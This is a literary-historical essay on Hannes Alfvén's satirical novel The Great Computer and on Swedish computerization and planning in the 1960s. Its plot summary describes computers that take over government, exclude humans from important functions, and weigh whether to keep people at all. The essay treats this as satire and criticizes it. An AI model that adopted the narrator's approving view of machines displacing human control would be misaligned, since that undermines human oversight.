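# Satire of technocracy and 1960s computerization in Hannes Alfvén's The Great Computer

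## The book, its author and Sweden in the 1960s

*The Great Computer* is a short satirical novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén (1908–1995), who published it in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. It is written as a history book by a historian of the far future, who may be a computer. The historian explains how people built the first computers and then handed over to them their work, knowledge, laws and finally government. The humor comes from the narrator's approval of every step. Alfvén's targets include efficiency pursued for its own sake, offices that never stop growing, faith in planning, and people's readiness to let a machine decide.

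The Swedish title is *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen*, "the tale of the great data machine". *Datamaskin* was then the ordinary Swedish word for a computer. According to *Maktens maskiner* ("machines of power") by Kaijser, Sjöblom and colleagues (2024), Professor Börje Langefors proposed the shorter *dator* in 1968, and it became standard after the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* adopted it a year later.

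### Origin and publication

Alfvén had never written science fiction. His Nobel Prize biography, *Hannes Alfvén*, lists three successive chairs at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm: theory of electricity from 1940, electronics from 1945 and plasma physics from 1963. He won the prize, in physics, in 1970.

Alfvén's daughter Inger, a writer, gave him the idea for the book when she asked him for a fairy tale for her five-year-old son, who had tired of Winnie the Pooh. Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, an essay on the novel and a planned opera based on it, describes a failed first draft in which two male engineers and a woman with red lips and no stated profession discussed the society of the future in flat, scientific dialogue. The subject also suited adults better than a child. Inger told him to find another angle. He remembered an old, unsuccessful German novel that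 described the future as if it were already past, borrowed the device, and finished the book in a few summer months.

The switch to a historian as narrator also made the satire possible. A historian can report the strangest arrangements as common knowledge because they have already happened, while engineers arguing about the future have to defend their ideas against objections.

Alfvén had read George Orwell and Aldous Huxley but disliked how science fiction writers mixed science and invention so that readers could not tell them apart. Publishing under a pen name, Olof Johannesson, kept the novel separate from his scientific work. It was a weak disguise, since his full name was Hannes Olof Gösta Alfvén and his father's first name was Johannes.

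Bonniers published the book in late autumn 1966, and the press immediately suspected a pseudonym. Triple Canopy writes that Alfvén was identified as the author within a few weeks and repeats a rumour that Bonniers leaked his name to stir up interest, but Kaijser and colleagues write that it took a while. They also describe Alfvén as unknown to the general public in 1966, whereas Triple Canopy describes him as already well known for his physics, his work for disarmament and his criticism of Swedish energy policy. His authorship must have been public by September 1967, when he spoke to reporters about the opera.

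Naomi Walford translated the book into English. SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof* lists three editions of her translation: *The Great Computer: A Vision* (Gollancz, London, 1968), *The Tale of the Big Computer: A Vision* (Coward-McCann, New York, 1968) and *The End of Man?* (Award Books paperback, 1969). A German translation followed in 1970. New editions appeared in Sweden in 1969, 1987 and 2016, according to a proposal for an English reissue that a historian at the Royal Institute of Technology posted on the funding site Manifund (2024).

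The cover of the American paperback advertised a rather different book, promising a "nightmare battle" between the last humans and the Big Computer. Schlock Value's blog post *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)* (2013) quotes the cover text. The proposal on Manifund stresses that the story is not about a computer uprising. The humans have merely become unnecessary, so nobody has to exterminate them.

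### The story in outline

The history begins with the formation of the Earth. Geological processes produced many of the substances in a computer but could not assemble one, so nature had to take a "lengthy, troublesome detour" through living things, and human beings matter because they completed it. A long age of cooperation follows the first computers. The teletotal, a home terminal that combines telephone, radio and television, allows a man half asleep in his armchair to appear at a meeting as an attentive listener. The minitotal puts the same connection on the wrist, and the neurototal, which surgeons insert into a nerve, connects the nervous system directly to the network. Computers take over most of the work of society, and a new form of government, the Complete Freedom Democracy, promises to spare citizens the trouble of working and thinking. Then the whole network stops at once. Nobody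 knows how to supply food, water or electricity without it, and most of humanity dies in the Great Disaster. The survivors reconstruct the old technology from archives and museums, and they conclude that it is safest to keep people away from the most important functions. The new computers repair and reproduce themselves. At the end they are still working out whether to keep human beings, for nostalgic reasons or as a reserve in case of another disaster.

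### Technocracy, bureaucracy and rational planning

Technocracy is rule by technical experts or technical methods, treating political choices as problems with a correct answer. Swedes were arguing about it within months of the book's appearance. In 1967 the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences proposed a national institute for the study of the future. *Choosing Futures* (Andersson, 2006) reports that the federation of white-collar unions objected, accusing the academy of "meritocratic attitudes" and of letting scientific expertise dominate at the expense of democratic interests.

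Bureaucracy is rule by permanent offices and their staff, who need not be experts. The Finance Ministry's approach to computers is an example. Bengt-Åke Berg, its budget director in the early 1970s, later recalled that officials there saw data machines as dangerous, uncontrollable and certain to make everything cost more, and felt powerless because of their own ignorance. So the ministry wanted "a police", in Berg's phrase, to ration and control what other agencies bought, and it gave the job to an agency it trusted.

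Rational planning is the belief that public bodies can find the best way to organize society through study and calculation. Sweden's *Långtidsutredningen*, a five-year economic plan concerned mainly with labour and public spending, rested on that belief. An elected government can hold this belief without surrendering any power to experts, and a bureaucracy can go on ruling long after its staff have stopped believing in the plan. The Swedish state's computer projects mixed rational planning, rule by experts and rule by bureaucracy.

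### Computers and planners in Sweden

The state had entered computing early. In 1947 parliament voted up to 2 million kronor for a machine, about 45 million in 2023 kronor. An American export licence soon looked hard to get, so a new government body, the Board for Computing Machinery, built its own computer. It opened Bark, which was made of standard telephone relays, on 28 April 1950, when only one or two digital computers were running outside the United States and Britain. Besk, an electronic machine that filled a room, followed in November 1953. People called it the fastest computer in the world, though Kaijser and colleagues think this was probably not quite true.

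Soldiers and codebreakers pressed hardest for the politicians of a country of six and a half million people to fund such an uncertain project. Three users with military connections, led by the aircraft maker Saab, took 69 percent of the paid time on Besk between January 1955 and June 1958. But Carlsson, in *On the Politics of Failure*, warns against exaggerating the military influence. Swedish engineers had advocated rationalization since the interwar years, and they described computing as a way to modernize research and society. Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946, thought along similar lines and saw the state's new research councils as tools for building a "strong" society.

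By the time Alfvén wrote his book, computers had reached the tax office. As the welfare state expanded between 1950 and 1975, the public sector grew from about 25 to 50 percent of the economy, taxes rose from 21 to 47 percent, and the share of the workforce in public employment went from about a tenth to nearly a quarter. Parliament decided in 1945 that employers should deduct tax from wages. The next year, new county offices began to run the population register, which the Church had kept by hand. They stamped an aluminium plate for each inhabitant with date of birth, sex, marital status, address and a personal number. Even with the plates, the tax reform gave the authorities much more work.

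From 1944 the State Organization Board was responsible for making the administration more efficient. Its head, Tarras Sällfors, had done more than anyone to bring the ideas of Frederick Taylor, the American founder of scientific management, into Swedish industry.

Parts of the attempt to computerize Sweden's tax and population records resemble a chapter of Alfvén's book. The finance minister, Gunnar Sträng, appointed a committee on data processing in 1955. The committee wanted computers, while the Organization Board at first preferred punched cards. In 1958 they agreed on one central computer and recommended a further group of experts. This new committee decided in 1959 that regional computers would be better, because they would make the system less vulnerable in a war, though they would cost about 15 percent more. The older committee persuaded it to accept a central installation in 1960.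 County governors protested, and in January 1962 the committee returned to recommending regional computers. Saab then lobbied for its own model against IBM's, and Sträng divided the order, with nine machines from IBM and five from Saab, for which *Dagens Nyheter* compared him to King Solomon. Tests in the winter of 1964–65 showed that the IBM machines were considerably slower. The authorities ordered newer ones from IBM but found these inferior to Saab's as well, and in 1969 parliament voted to replace them.

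Sträng meanwhile gave Statskontoret, the agency that had taken over rationalization from the Organization Board in 1961, responsibility for the whole field. On 1 July 1963 the government closed the Board for Computing Machinery and moved its 120 employees into Statskontoret, which until then had employed just under a hundred people. A second reorganization two years later added forty posts. By July 1967 the agency was describing itself as the largest computer customer in Europe.

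Civil servants seldom lost their jobs to computers in these years. Kaijser and colleagues found that the agencies generally wanted room to expand, as they had new benefits to pay out and new taxes to collect. At the state railways, however, a seat-reservation system that started in April 1970 left a considerable share of the former ticket clerks, nearly all of them women, without work. The book, in which each reorganization replaces another group of people with machines and administrators, therefore exaggerated what the Swedish civil service was doing in 1966, though it exaggerated the growth of the administration less.

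The machines also needed a lot of manual work. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) cites figures of about 130 computers in Sweden in 1963, roughly a quarter of them in public administration. *Organising Computing Work* (Ravanis, 2025) describes the country's most advanced computing centre that year, at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An ordinary job there took four to five hours, of which computing took two minutes. Staff spent the rest of the time registering orders, punching and sorting cards, carrying them to another machine that copied them to magnetic tape, and doing the same in reverse with the results.

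Alfvén extrapolated the confidence that surrounded computers. The Social Democrats, who governed until 1976, had campaigned in 1956 with the catchwords "atoms and automation". Their great project was the *folkhem*, the "people's home", a welfare state they meant to build through economic and social planning. Andersson describes their sense that they owned the future and had found a Swedish path between capitalism and communism. On her account, this mood had gone by the end of the 1960s, when growth had begun to look destructive and change seemed to be escaping political control. The government responded with more planning, and in 1971, five years after Alfvén's history of the future appeared, it appointed a working group under the minister Alva Myrdal to study the future.

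### Few critics in 1966

Very few people in Sweden were criticizing computers when the book came out. Ilshammar went through the bills and questions on computer policy that members of parliament put forward between 1960 and 1973, and found that politicians in the early 1960s treated computerization as a rational and positive development that needed no political control. They turned abruptly to criticism only between 1969 and 1970. Privacy first came up in December 1967, after a company had microfilmed the register of a local housing authority, put it on a computer and offered the data for sale. The census of autumn 1970 caused a public outcry, and in 1973 Sweden became the first country to pass a data protection act. Ilshammar calls Alfvén's novel a "dark satire" that appeared almost four years before the great debate.

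Sweden had already had one debate about automation in factories and offices, which peaked in the election year 1956. People disagreed over whether automation would bring productivity and better working conditions or boredom and unemployment. Historians treat no book from that debate as a forerunner of Alfvén's. Kaijser and colleagues call his the first Swedish book critical of computers, "in ironic form", and point out that it anticipated three debates of the next two decades: over privacy, the loss of jobs and of interesting work, and the vulnerability of a society that depends on its computers.

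Parliamentary motions are a narrow measure of opinion, since people can complain about computers for years before a politician proposes anything, but other evidence points the same way. Henriksson, in *When Computers Became of Interest in Politics*, remembers computers as uncontroversial until the late 1960s. He was one of the young radicals who then made them controversial, so he had some reason to date the start of the controversy to his own arrival, but he admits that he spent the first half of the decade telling everyone how much computers would strengthen the human intellect. Delin's 1967 magazine article *Om datamaskiner* ("On computers") shows the tone at the time, without hindsight. He wrote that computers had come to stay and were widening human abilities in one field after another, though he did complain that Statskontoret seemed to prefer buying the government's computers from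 IBM.

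## Efficiency and bureaucracy as targets of the satire

The first people to lose their jobs in *The Great Computer* are factory workers and clerks, and the narrator is glad to report that none of them ends up unemployed. Computers start with the accounts of banks and businesses, move on to the stockroom and then run the factory floor. A fully automated factory turns raw material into finished goods with no one inside except the men who service the machines. The dismissed workers retrain as maintenance men, and in Naomi Walford's 1968 translation "their numbers rapidly increased". Computers take over the clerks' work too, but programming needs a large staff, so more and more people learn to program.

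A firm normally automates to make the same goods with fewer people, but here it acquires a growing staff of different people, and the narrator never compares the numbers before and after. The gain the narrator does mention is that the old friction between workers and office staff "automatically disappeared", because there were no longer any workers or office staff. In this joke, which Alfvén repeats throughout the book, the reformers solve a problem by abolishing the people who had it. Problems of school discipline also end "automatically" when lessons by teletotal empty the schools.

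Automating one department forces the next to automate. Salesmen used to win over a buyer in person, but charm is useless once the buyer's firm leaves its purchasing to a computer. The seller then has to install one too, because "only a computer could out-talk a computer". The managers already let the computer choose among their plans, but they go on taking business trips for a long time because, the narrator explains, "there must be moderation in all things, even in automation."

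Alfvén leaves out mass unemployment, one of the fears in the Swedish automation debate of 1956. His displaced workers stay busy looking after the machines that were meant to save them work.

### The health factory

When the book turns to medicine, the law already requires everyone to wear a minitotal. A small attachment, the hygitotal, sends the wearer's temperature, pulse and blood pressure to a health centre, where computers can detect a chill before it develops. This invention is useful, but the trouble begins when people apply the economic principle that anything without a price is worthless. They put a price on health to make sure that everyone appreciates its true worth. Industry can then produce health like any other goods, and health factories replace the hospitals.

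The Great Computer describes medical care as a form of manufacturing, with patients as the raw material and healthy people as the finished product. "Unfortunately there were also waste products," the narrator adds, as in every kind of manufacture. A conveyor belt carries the patient through a diagnostic channel, where needles go in with perfect precision while a loudspeaker alternates soothing music with cheerful remarks. Machines put pills in the patient's mouth. Computers guide the scalpels, and an "ultramodern sewing machine" closes the wound. Another belt takes patients who die through an automatic autopsy to a crematorium. Their relatives collect a tasteful urn while a loudspeaker plays psalms. An automatic shovel delivers three portions of earth in hygienic plastic packaging, in place of the three scoops that a Swedish priest drops on the coffin.

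The factory that treats patients speeds up its belt as its techniques improve. Speed is a reasonable measure in a car plant, where a faster line means cheaper cars, but in a hospital it matters only if the patients recover, and the narrator gives no recovery rate. The narrator says instead that nobody dies any longer of a doctor's carelessness or a nurse's negligence, which is true because the factory has no doctors or nurses. Some patients do die under treatment, which the narrator excuses by saying that even the best machine has technical weaknesses and that people have to die sometime.

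Both of Alfvén's parents were physicians, and MacTutor's *Hannes Olof Gösta Alfvén* describes his mother as one of the first women in the profession in Sweden. Alfvén's narrator ends the chapter on health by welcoming the removal of "doctors, teachers, and other so-called intellectuals". In the narrator's account, these groups had always been "awkward and quarrelsome and difficult to organize", but were easy to get rid of because they were so small. The "progressive elements of society" had made it their aim to "eliminate" them. The narrator uses the language of a political purge in a calm, satisfied tone.

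The narrator, who has already blamed careless doctors for some deaths, here criticizes doctors for being hard to organize and does not mention how they treated their patients. A doctor may quarrel with the management on a patient's behalf, but the reformers now want a smooth organization for its own sake and see anyone who argues as an obstacle.

### The reorganization department

The people who carry out these reforms stay in the background until the narrator tries to explain the Great Disaster. The 1968 translation calls them "skilled reorganization-experts and administrators". They started with factory workers and clerks, went on to the intellectuals, and then abolished managers and governments. Each time they "organized out" another group, their own department grew. The narrator sees two advantages in this growth, which prevented unemployment and sped up the next reorganization.

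Eventually only organizers, programmers and maintenance staff remain. The department could close at this point if reorganization were a means to a better society. But its staff need further reorganizations to justify their jobs, and the only jobs left to abolish are one another's.

Alfvén compares the organizers to a shipwrecked crew on a desert island whose food has run out. Each man realizes that somebody will have to begin the cannibalism, and that whoever objects will probably be eaten first. The organizers worked together in perfect harmony as long as there were outsiders to remove. Now each faction has a reason to strike first, even if all would rather have gone on as before.

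Since computers run everything, whoever controls the central ones will win. The factions prepare by connecting more and more factories directly and exclusively to the central computers. This looks like another step towards an efficient society, but it also means a failure at the centre will stop everything. The factions fight the war by sending signals into the network to disrupt each other's computers, without using bombs, and the fighting may have lasted less than a second.

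### Rival explanations of the Great Disaster

The war between the factions is only a theory, but the historians in the book agree that a worldwide system of production and distribution, built for maximum efficiency, had come to depend on a few central computers. Such a system tends to oscillate. A correction that comes too late or is too strong requires another in the opposite direction, and the swings can grow until the system fails. People had studied the problem at length and generally believed they had it under control. Alfvén, a former professor of electronics, was familiar with such problems.

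Two of the theories are purely technical. In one, a central computer sends out a faulty signal that cuts off its own electricity. Without power it cannot send a correction, and the failure spreads through the network. In the other, a minor fault occurs at the edge of the network. The central computers normally deal with such faults by "requisitioning" other machines to help calculate a repair, but this time they mistakenly take the ones that control the power supply.

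Other historians doubt that bad luck was the whole story. Earlier societies had recovered from slumps in a few years, whereas this one fell "like a house of cards". They blame a defect in the society itself, either the war between the administrators or Parkinson's Law, which says that offices grow regardless of how much work they have.

The narrator doesn't settle what caused the collapse. The survivors had to relearn how to feed and warm themselves and had no time to preserve evidence. The theories are also more compatible than the historians' dispute suggests, since a faction could hardly have brought down the world with a few signals unless the network was already unstable.

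The survivors still act on the theory of a "bureaucratic disaster". Short of maintenance staff, they build computers that maintain themselves, which proves so easy that they wonder why nobody had done it before. They discover that someone had proposed a bill for it long before the Disaster, but the bill had failed. The reason "seemed to be" sabotage by a clique of bureaucrats who would have lost their hold over the machines. So the survivors resolve to put every vital function of society under the control of computers. They then worry that the engineers who help to build the computers might panic in an emergency, go on strike, or exploit their position as the bureaucrats had done, so they decide that computers must build the computers too. Their suspicion of bureaucrats has become an argument against trusting human beings with anything important. If the narrator is one of the new computers,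 it has an obvious interest in a history that blames the people in charge.

### Parkinson's Law

The British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson published his law in an essay in *The Economist* in November 1955 and expanded it into a book two years later. The essay opens with the sentence that made it famous: "Work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion." Parkinson's main subject, however, was the growth of offices. He argued that the number of officials has little to do with the amount of work, because officials want subordinates but not rivals, and they make work for each other.

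Parkinson's example is an official who feels overworked. He avoids sharing the job with a colleague, who would then compete with him for promotion, and asks for two assistants. A single assistant might become a rival, while two will keep each other in check. In time the assistants also feel overworked, and each of them gets two assistants. Seven people now do what one did before, and all of them are busy drafting, passing round and correcting one another's papers. Parkinson supported the argument with figures from the British Admiralty. Between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships in commission fell from 62 to 20, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. He estimated that an office staff would normally grow by 5 to 7 percent a year, whether or not there was any work to do.

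Alfvén's narrator summarizes Parkinson's law in a harsher form, saying that a department grows faster the less work it has, because idle staff can devote themselves to expansion. Parkinson had claimed only that growth did not depend on the workload. The narrator also follows the growth to its limit, where everyone in society is a bureaucrat and the process has to stop. If officials made up 1 percent of a constant population and their number grew by 6 percent a year, this would take only about eighty years.

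Parkinson's essay was a humorous piece that used statistics, but the future historians treat it as a "profound theoretical study". The narrator says that only sociologists and administrators refused to take it seriously, partly because Parkinson was witty, "and this always riles people". Alfvén, a physicist publishing a comic history of the world, could expect the same reaction.

Parkinson's Law is also the more worrying of the two theories that blame the administrators, because it requires only ordinary, hard-working officials who want assistants. The other theory, a war between factions, requires ambitious people who plot against each other.

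### Experts against administrators

The rulers in the book are part technocrat and part bureaucrat. The narrator attributes the great changes in society to "technical progress and the parallel growth of bureaucracy", but the reorganizers are experts only in organizing. They do away with the people who know about medicine or teaching, using technical methods such as pricing, conveyor belts and calculation. Alfvén's main target is therefore the administrator with a computer rather than the specialist, though he also satirizes the computer itself. Peratt (1988), in *Dean of the Plasma Dissidents*, writes that Alfvén had long distrusted computers and became interested in using them for his own research only when supercomputer simulations of plasmas began to reproduce the noise found in real ones.

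Alfvén had worked inside Swedish administration. According to Pease's *Obituary* (1995), he sat on the country's Atomic Energy Board from 1956 to 1968 and advised the government on science from 1961 to 1967. He resigned from the Board after objecting more and more strongly to a Swedish reactor design.

Alfvén opposed the Marviken reactor on the Baltic coast, which the state power company Vattenfall and the partly state-owned AB Atomenergi built together. Vattenfall's *Ågesta nuclear combined heat and power plant* explains the original idea, which was to run reactors on Swedish uranium so that the country would not depend on foreign fuel and could secretly make plutonium for a bomb. In 1962 AB Atomenergi switched to a design with superheated steam, which was untried in practice and required enriched uranium that Sweden had to buy abroad. Construction began in 1965, but the project ended in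 1970, when it had become clear that the reactor might be unstable. From 1974 the plant burned oil. The historian Per Högselius told Universitetsläraren that he considers the project one of the worst failures in Swedish industrial history. A programme meant to free Sweden from imported fuel had produced an oil-fired power station, an outcome that would have suited Alfvén's satire but came after he wrote the book.

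In 1972 Alfvén gave his side of the quarrel in an article in *Impact*, a UNESCO journal. The article is very probably "Science, Technocracy, and the Politico-Economic Power", a piece from that year in UC San Diego Library's *Hannes Alfvén Papers, 1945-1991*. According to Dixon (1972), in *Right scrutiny*, Alfvén said that the government cut his research institute's grants because he opposed Marviken, which he had kept criticizing after a warning that this might cost him money. Alfvén argued that a highly complex society cannot function if many of its best experts are "muzzled". Dixon admitted that this sounded like special pleading by a scientist, but he thought the problem was real.

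The dates do not support reading *The Great Computer* as Alfvén's revenge for the lost grants. Dixon dates the cut only to "some years ago", which could mean before or after 1966. Alfvén left Sweden in 1967, saying, "My work is no longer desired in this country." Both MacTutor and Peratt connect his departure with a lack of money for fusion energy research, and neither mentions Marviken. He soon made peace with the government and then divided his time between Stockholm and California. The 1972 article is better evidence of what he thought about experts and officials than of why he wrote the book.

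The dispute over Marviken was under way when the book came out. Bröms's 1966 article *Atomenergipolitiken* ("atomic energy policy") describes a heated debate about a programme that had already cost nearly two billion kronor. Bröms thought the experts had too much power and that Parliament had kept quiet for two decades while they made the decisions over the taxpayers' heads. He explained the silence with another of Parkinson's laws, which holds that an assembly spends the least time on the largest and most difficult questions. He also wondered whether AB Atomenergi had cared more about what was scientifically interesting than about what would sell.

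The same reactor could serve as an example of technocracy or of officials silencing an expert, and both descriptions may be accurate. AB Atomenergi had about 270 graduates on a staff of more than 1,500, and the government could follow their advice while punishing a professor who disagreed with them. Alfvén left this kind of conflict between experts out of his novel, where the experts in medicine and teaching are all victims and the reorganizers agree with each other until no one is left to reorganize.

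## Rational planning and the handing over of judgment to machines

The reorganizers in *The Great Computer* meet little resistance, partly because mathematicians have proved that people cannot run a society by themselves. The narrator introduces the proof early on, while puzzling over how politicians could organize mass murder in the world wars when, in most countries, nobody could enter politics without impeccable morals. Writers of the time hoped that moral progress would end war. The narrator thinks these writers misunderstood the problem, which was that human brains are slow.

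### The Sociological Complexity Theorem

According to the Sociological Complexity Theorem, organizing a society is too complex a task for a human brain, or even for many brains working together. In Naomi Walford's 1968 translation, the argument starts from the demand that a society be stable, so that it does not slide into war, and progressive, because people whose living conditions stop improving become discontented and revolt.

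To organize such a society rationally, somebody must first study it thoroughly, then choose measures and carry them out. The rulers of a society that never changes have time to find a satisfactory system by trial and error, but in a progressive society scientists and engineers keep making discoveries during the study. By the time the measures take effect, the situation has changed and may call for the opposite, so the measures usually add to the chaos. The leaders then start again, "perpetually chasing their own tails".

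The narrator grants that enough people working together could in principle think fast enough. But they would have to communicate by speech and writing, which is slow, and an organization becomes less effective as it grows.

The narrator compares the planner to a weather forecaster. With observations from enough stations, a forecaster can set up and solve equations that predict the weather three days ahead. Before computers, the calculation took more than three days, so the forecast came too late. Governments in the book act about ten years late, because ministers need at least five years to notice a change in society and another five to act on it. By then their measures usually do more harm than good.

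The narrator praises the "mathematically cogent proof" as one of the finest scientific achievements of its age but never gives it, because the details would go beyond the scope of the book.

### Weak points in the argument

Few people would object to a stable and progressive society, but the narrator defines those terms only by peace and living standards. People also disagree about what counts as an improvement, and faster calculation does not settle that. The narrator half admits this in a later chapter, where the government's last useful task is to find compromises between groups with opposing interests. Technocracy becomes complete when computers take over this task too, because they can "as a rule" work out a compromise that everyone accepts.

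The theorem's weakest premise is that somebody must study the whole of society before improving it. A shopkeeper orders more of what sells, and a parliament repeals a law that has worked badly, without understanding society as a whole. The narrator allows this kind of trial and error only in a static society and doesn't explain why a changing one could not also correct its mistakes piece by piece. The theorem therefore discredits human planners but keeps their main assumption, that improving society requires understanding all of it, so someone who believed in planning could accept the theorem and ask for a faster planner.

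The premise about speed has more support. Committees spent almost ten years on Sweden's tax computers, and the IBM machines still turned out to be too slow. But parliament passed the data protection act less than three years after the 1970 census caused an outcry, and even a late law can do some good. Ilshammar notes that both government and parliament described the act as only a first step, which is a sensible way to legislate about something that keeps changing.

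The narrator's example of failed planning is the big city. Its leaders promised to improve traffic, reduce noise and clean the air, but all three got worse. Slow thinking is only one possible explanation, and for a long time the future historians preferred others, such as an unconscious human urge to collect stone.

Large organizations can be slow and wasteful, as Parkinson argued, but that does not make them useless. The weather forecast in the narrator's own comparison depends on people at many stations sending in observations.

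Even if all the premises were true, they would show only that people cannot organize society, not that computers can. The narrator supports the second claim with another comparison. Human muscles were too weak for flight, so inventors had to wait for the internal combustion engine, and reformers likewise had to wait for the computer. But people had been flying in balloons without engines since 1783. An engine also does not make a badly designed aircraft fly, so computers might be necessary for a good society without being enough.

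Weather forecasters also had an advantage over planners, because they already knew the equations and lacked only the time to solve them. Nobody has such equations for a society. People may also change their plans when they hear a prediction about themselves, whereas the weather does not react to a forecast.

The one great success of Alfvén's computers is ending war. They predict how international disputes will turn out, and countries learn to prefer a compromise to a ruinous war. But the computers also speed up the changes that planners were supposed to be too slow to follow. Once the government was gone, society "began to develop much more quickly". The system that the computers run then collapses within days, although stability was one of the theorem's two requirements. The narrator keeps citing the theorem without acknowledging this failure.

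### Managers, pupils and convicts

People in the book give up their judgment a little at a time, and usually somebody tells them that they are now freer. A company's managing director has to choose among three plans. The computer calculates that one will make a loss, one a small gain and one a large profit, and it is his duty to choose the large profit. The narrator says that the director could be sure the computer was right, and adds in brackets that he had to be, because the calculation was far too complex for him to check. All he has to do is pick the highest of three figures. A computer can do this in less than a microsecond, so he leaves it to the machine when he goes on holiday. Later the computers read the machinery catalogues for him, follow raw material prices and finally draw up the plans themselves.

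The teletotal connects every home to the central library, giving schoolchildren access to everything that people and computers have ever learned. Memorizing what a machine stores more reliably seems pointless, so the reformers abolish one course after another until they arrive at the "nullity school". Its pupils may learn whatever they like, or "renounce their right to any learning whatsoever". The narrator calls the end of compulsory schooling a democratic reform, because it closes the gap between those who know things and those who do not. People now look up what they need to know, and the narrator gives solving a crossword puzzle as an example.

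In the courts, computers hold the laws, weigh the evidence and print the sentence on a punched card about a second later. The laws can be as complicated as anyone wants because lawyers no longer have to understand them. A convicted person may appeal on the ground that someone wired or programmed the computer wrongly. He receives all the wiring diagrams and a punched paper tape of everything the computer did during the trial. If he can find a single indefensible error in one of the "milelong tapes", he gets a new trial, and the narrator concludes that "thus justice was guaranteed".

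### The minitotal and preventive internment

For technical reasons the minitotal has to stay in contact with the nearest radio station, so computers can always locate its wearer. The authorities see how useful this is for catching criminals and make everyone wear one. An alarm sounds if anybody tries to take it off. After a crime, the police only have to look up who was there.

The authorities then try to prevent crimes. A psychological computer tests every citizen through the minitotal several times a year, and it tests people with abnormal tendencies more often. If the results suggest a high risk of crime, the authorities intern the person and treat him until daily tests show that he is harmless. The narrator says that this "did not of course commit the suspect in any way". A convict can search his tapes for a mistake, but the narrator mentions no appeal for people interned on the basis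 of risk. Offences in any one category become rarer, but the number of categories grows so fast that total crime increases and the courts need more computers.

The narrator thinks it very fortunate that the minitotal did not exist in the age of dictatorships, when a despot could have used it for "unspeakable oppression", and sees no such danger in a perfect democracy. The narrator even says that the minitotal was a prerequisite for the Complete Freedom Democracy, "as we shall later see", but the chapter on the new constitution never mentions it, so the reader has to work out why the freest society in history needs a device that nobody may take off.

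### The government and the voters

The government gives up its power by mistake. Ministers are too busy staying in office to follow technical developments. When technicians propose a new computer to reorganize the administration, the ministers look at the wiring diagram and do not see that the computer makes them superfluous. They approve the plan, and the technicians connect the new machine to the computers of parliament and the civil service. The ministers then find that they have abolished themselves. They try desperately to regain control, but none of them can program a computer.

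In The Great Computer, technicians mount the new government computer in a gilt frame with a large gilt crown on top and the inscription "H. M. Government Machine". Ministers may sign once on every mile of tape it produces, and they may travel round the country making speeches about its wise measures. Other computers soon take over its functions, leaving an empty shell that prints tape for ministers to sign. It ends up among the ruins of the abandoned capital, where tourists can still see traces of the gilding.

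Real politicians were harder to persuade than those in the book. In 1972 the Swedish government wanted a computerized central population register. A state agency said the register would improve privacy, and a parliamentary committee proposed a board to oversee it. According to Ilshammar, the majority in parliament still refused because it wanted laws in place before the computers.

With the government gone, parliament meets by teletotal and no longer needs a hall. The number of members keeps rising because it seems a pity to turn away so many able candidates. People then conclude that elections are undemocratic, because they give the winners more power than everyone else. The Complete Freedom Democracy solves this by making every citizen a member of parliament. Everyone may speak, but the speeches run on many channels at once, so nobody hears them all. A bell in each home announces the vote.

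Most citizens cannot follow bills that computers have taken a long time to work out. A new rule therefore lists the proposal the computers consider best as Proposal No. 1, to general satisfaction. Anyone who finds even voting this way a nuisance can use an "automatic voter", a teletotal attachment that votes yes to No. 1 and no to everything else.

Swedes had recently discussed whether democracy could work like this. *Funderingar kring makt och expertis* ("reflections on power and expertise"), a 1966 article by von Schwerin, recalls a television debate in which the writer Artur Lundkvist said that democracy would be absurd if everybody had to decide about everything. Lundkvist wanted people to have a say in matters they understood, whereas Alfvén's citizens have a say in everything despite understanding almost none of it.

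The narrator maintains that this is still democracy. A citizen who believes he understands a bill better than the computers may switch off the automatic voter and support No. 2 or No. 3 without penalty. Members of the old parliaments, the narrator adds, seldom dared to vote against their party, and most stayed away from debates until a bell called them in. There was some truth in this criticism of parliaments. Von Schwerin described how Swedish experts in business, the civil service and the large organizations agreed on a rational solution among themselves and left parliament to "sigh yes and amen" to it afterwards.

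But a member who defied his party usually knew what he was objecting to, and in a close vote he could help to defeat it. His voters could also choose another party at the next election. A citizen of the Complete Freedom Democracy has no good way to judge a bill, his neighbours' automatic voters will outvote him, and he cannot vote out the computers that rank the proposals. The state can safely leave him unpunished because he has no chance of changing anything.

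The manager, the pupil, the convict, the minister and the voter all keep a right to decide, or gain a larger one, while they lose the knowledge they would need to use it. The narrator considers only the rights and therefore sees steady progress. The historian of ideas Sven-Eric Liedman, whose reading Ilshammar summarizes, thinks technology in the book takes away freedom of thought without any draconian laws, by removing people's will and ability to think for themselves. He thinks this makes Alfvén's state milder than the one in Orwell's *1984*, and more dangerous. His description fits the manager and the voters, but it overlooks two draconian measures, the compulsory minitotal and the internment of innocent people.

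A historian's Manifund proposal emphasizes how willingly people in the book hand over control once they see what computers can do. The manager and the voters are glad to be rid of the trouble, but the ministers lose power through ignorance and fight to get it back, and nobody asks the people who must either wear a minitotal or be interned.

### Lost skills and the lesson of the Disaster

When the teletotal stops working, people at first take it calmly and joke with their neighbours. Within about two days they are hungry and thirsty. They need firewood, but few people know how to use an axe. Axes are also scarce, so people plunder the museums, and even flint axes come back into use. Farming has almost disappeared because factories make the food. People who had gardened, fished or hunted as a hobby have the best chance of surviving.

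The narrator calls ignorance the greatest obstacle to recovery. The computers contain all the knowledge anyone could need, but without electricity nobody can reach it. The nullity school had assumed that a machine's memory was safer than a schoolboy's. The survivors start founding schools again, and they also have to learn each other's languages, which the translating computers had made unnecessary.

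Some people manage to disconnect the automatic controls and restart a few power stations and factories, but knowledge alone would not have saved everyone. The factories soon run out of raw materials because the factories that supply them are still idle, and the power stations then stop for lack of spare parts. Still, the survivors might have concluded that a society should keep some people who can do things without computers, and some farms and workshops that do not depend on a central network.

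The earlier society knew that people could not organize themselves, but trusted them to do it in partnership with computers. The survivors decide that even this was too much trust. Computers could make up for a weak intellect, but "it was his moral sense that failed", the narrator writes of man, so people must stay out of the important work of organizing society altogether. At the beginning of the book, the theorem explained war by slow brains and dismissed the hope of moral progress. After society collapses despite the speed of its computers, the survivors blame bad morals instead, and their remedy is more computers.

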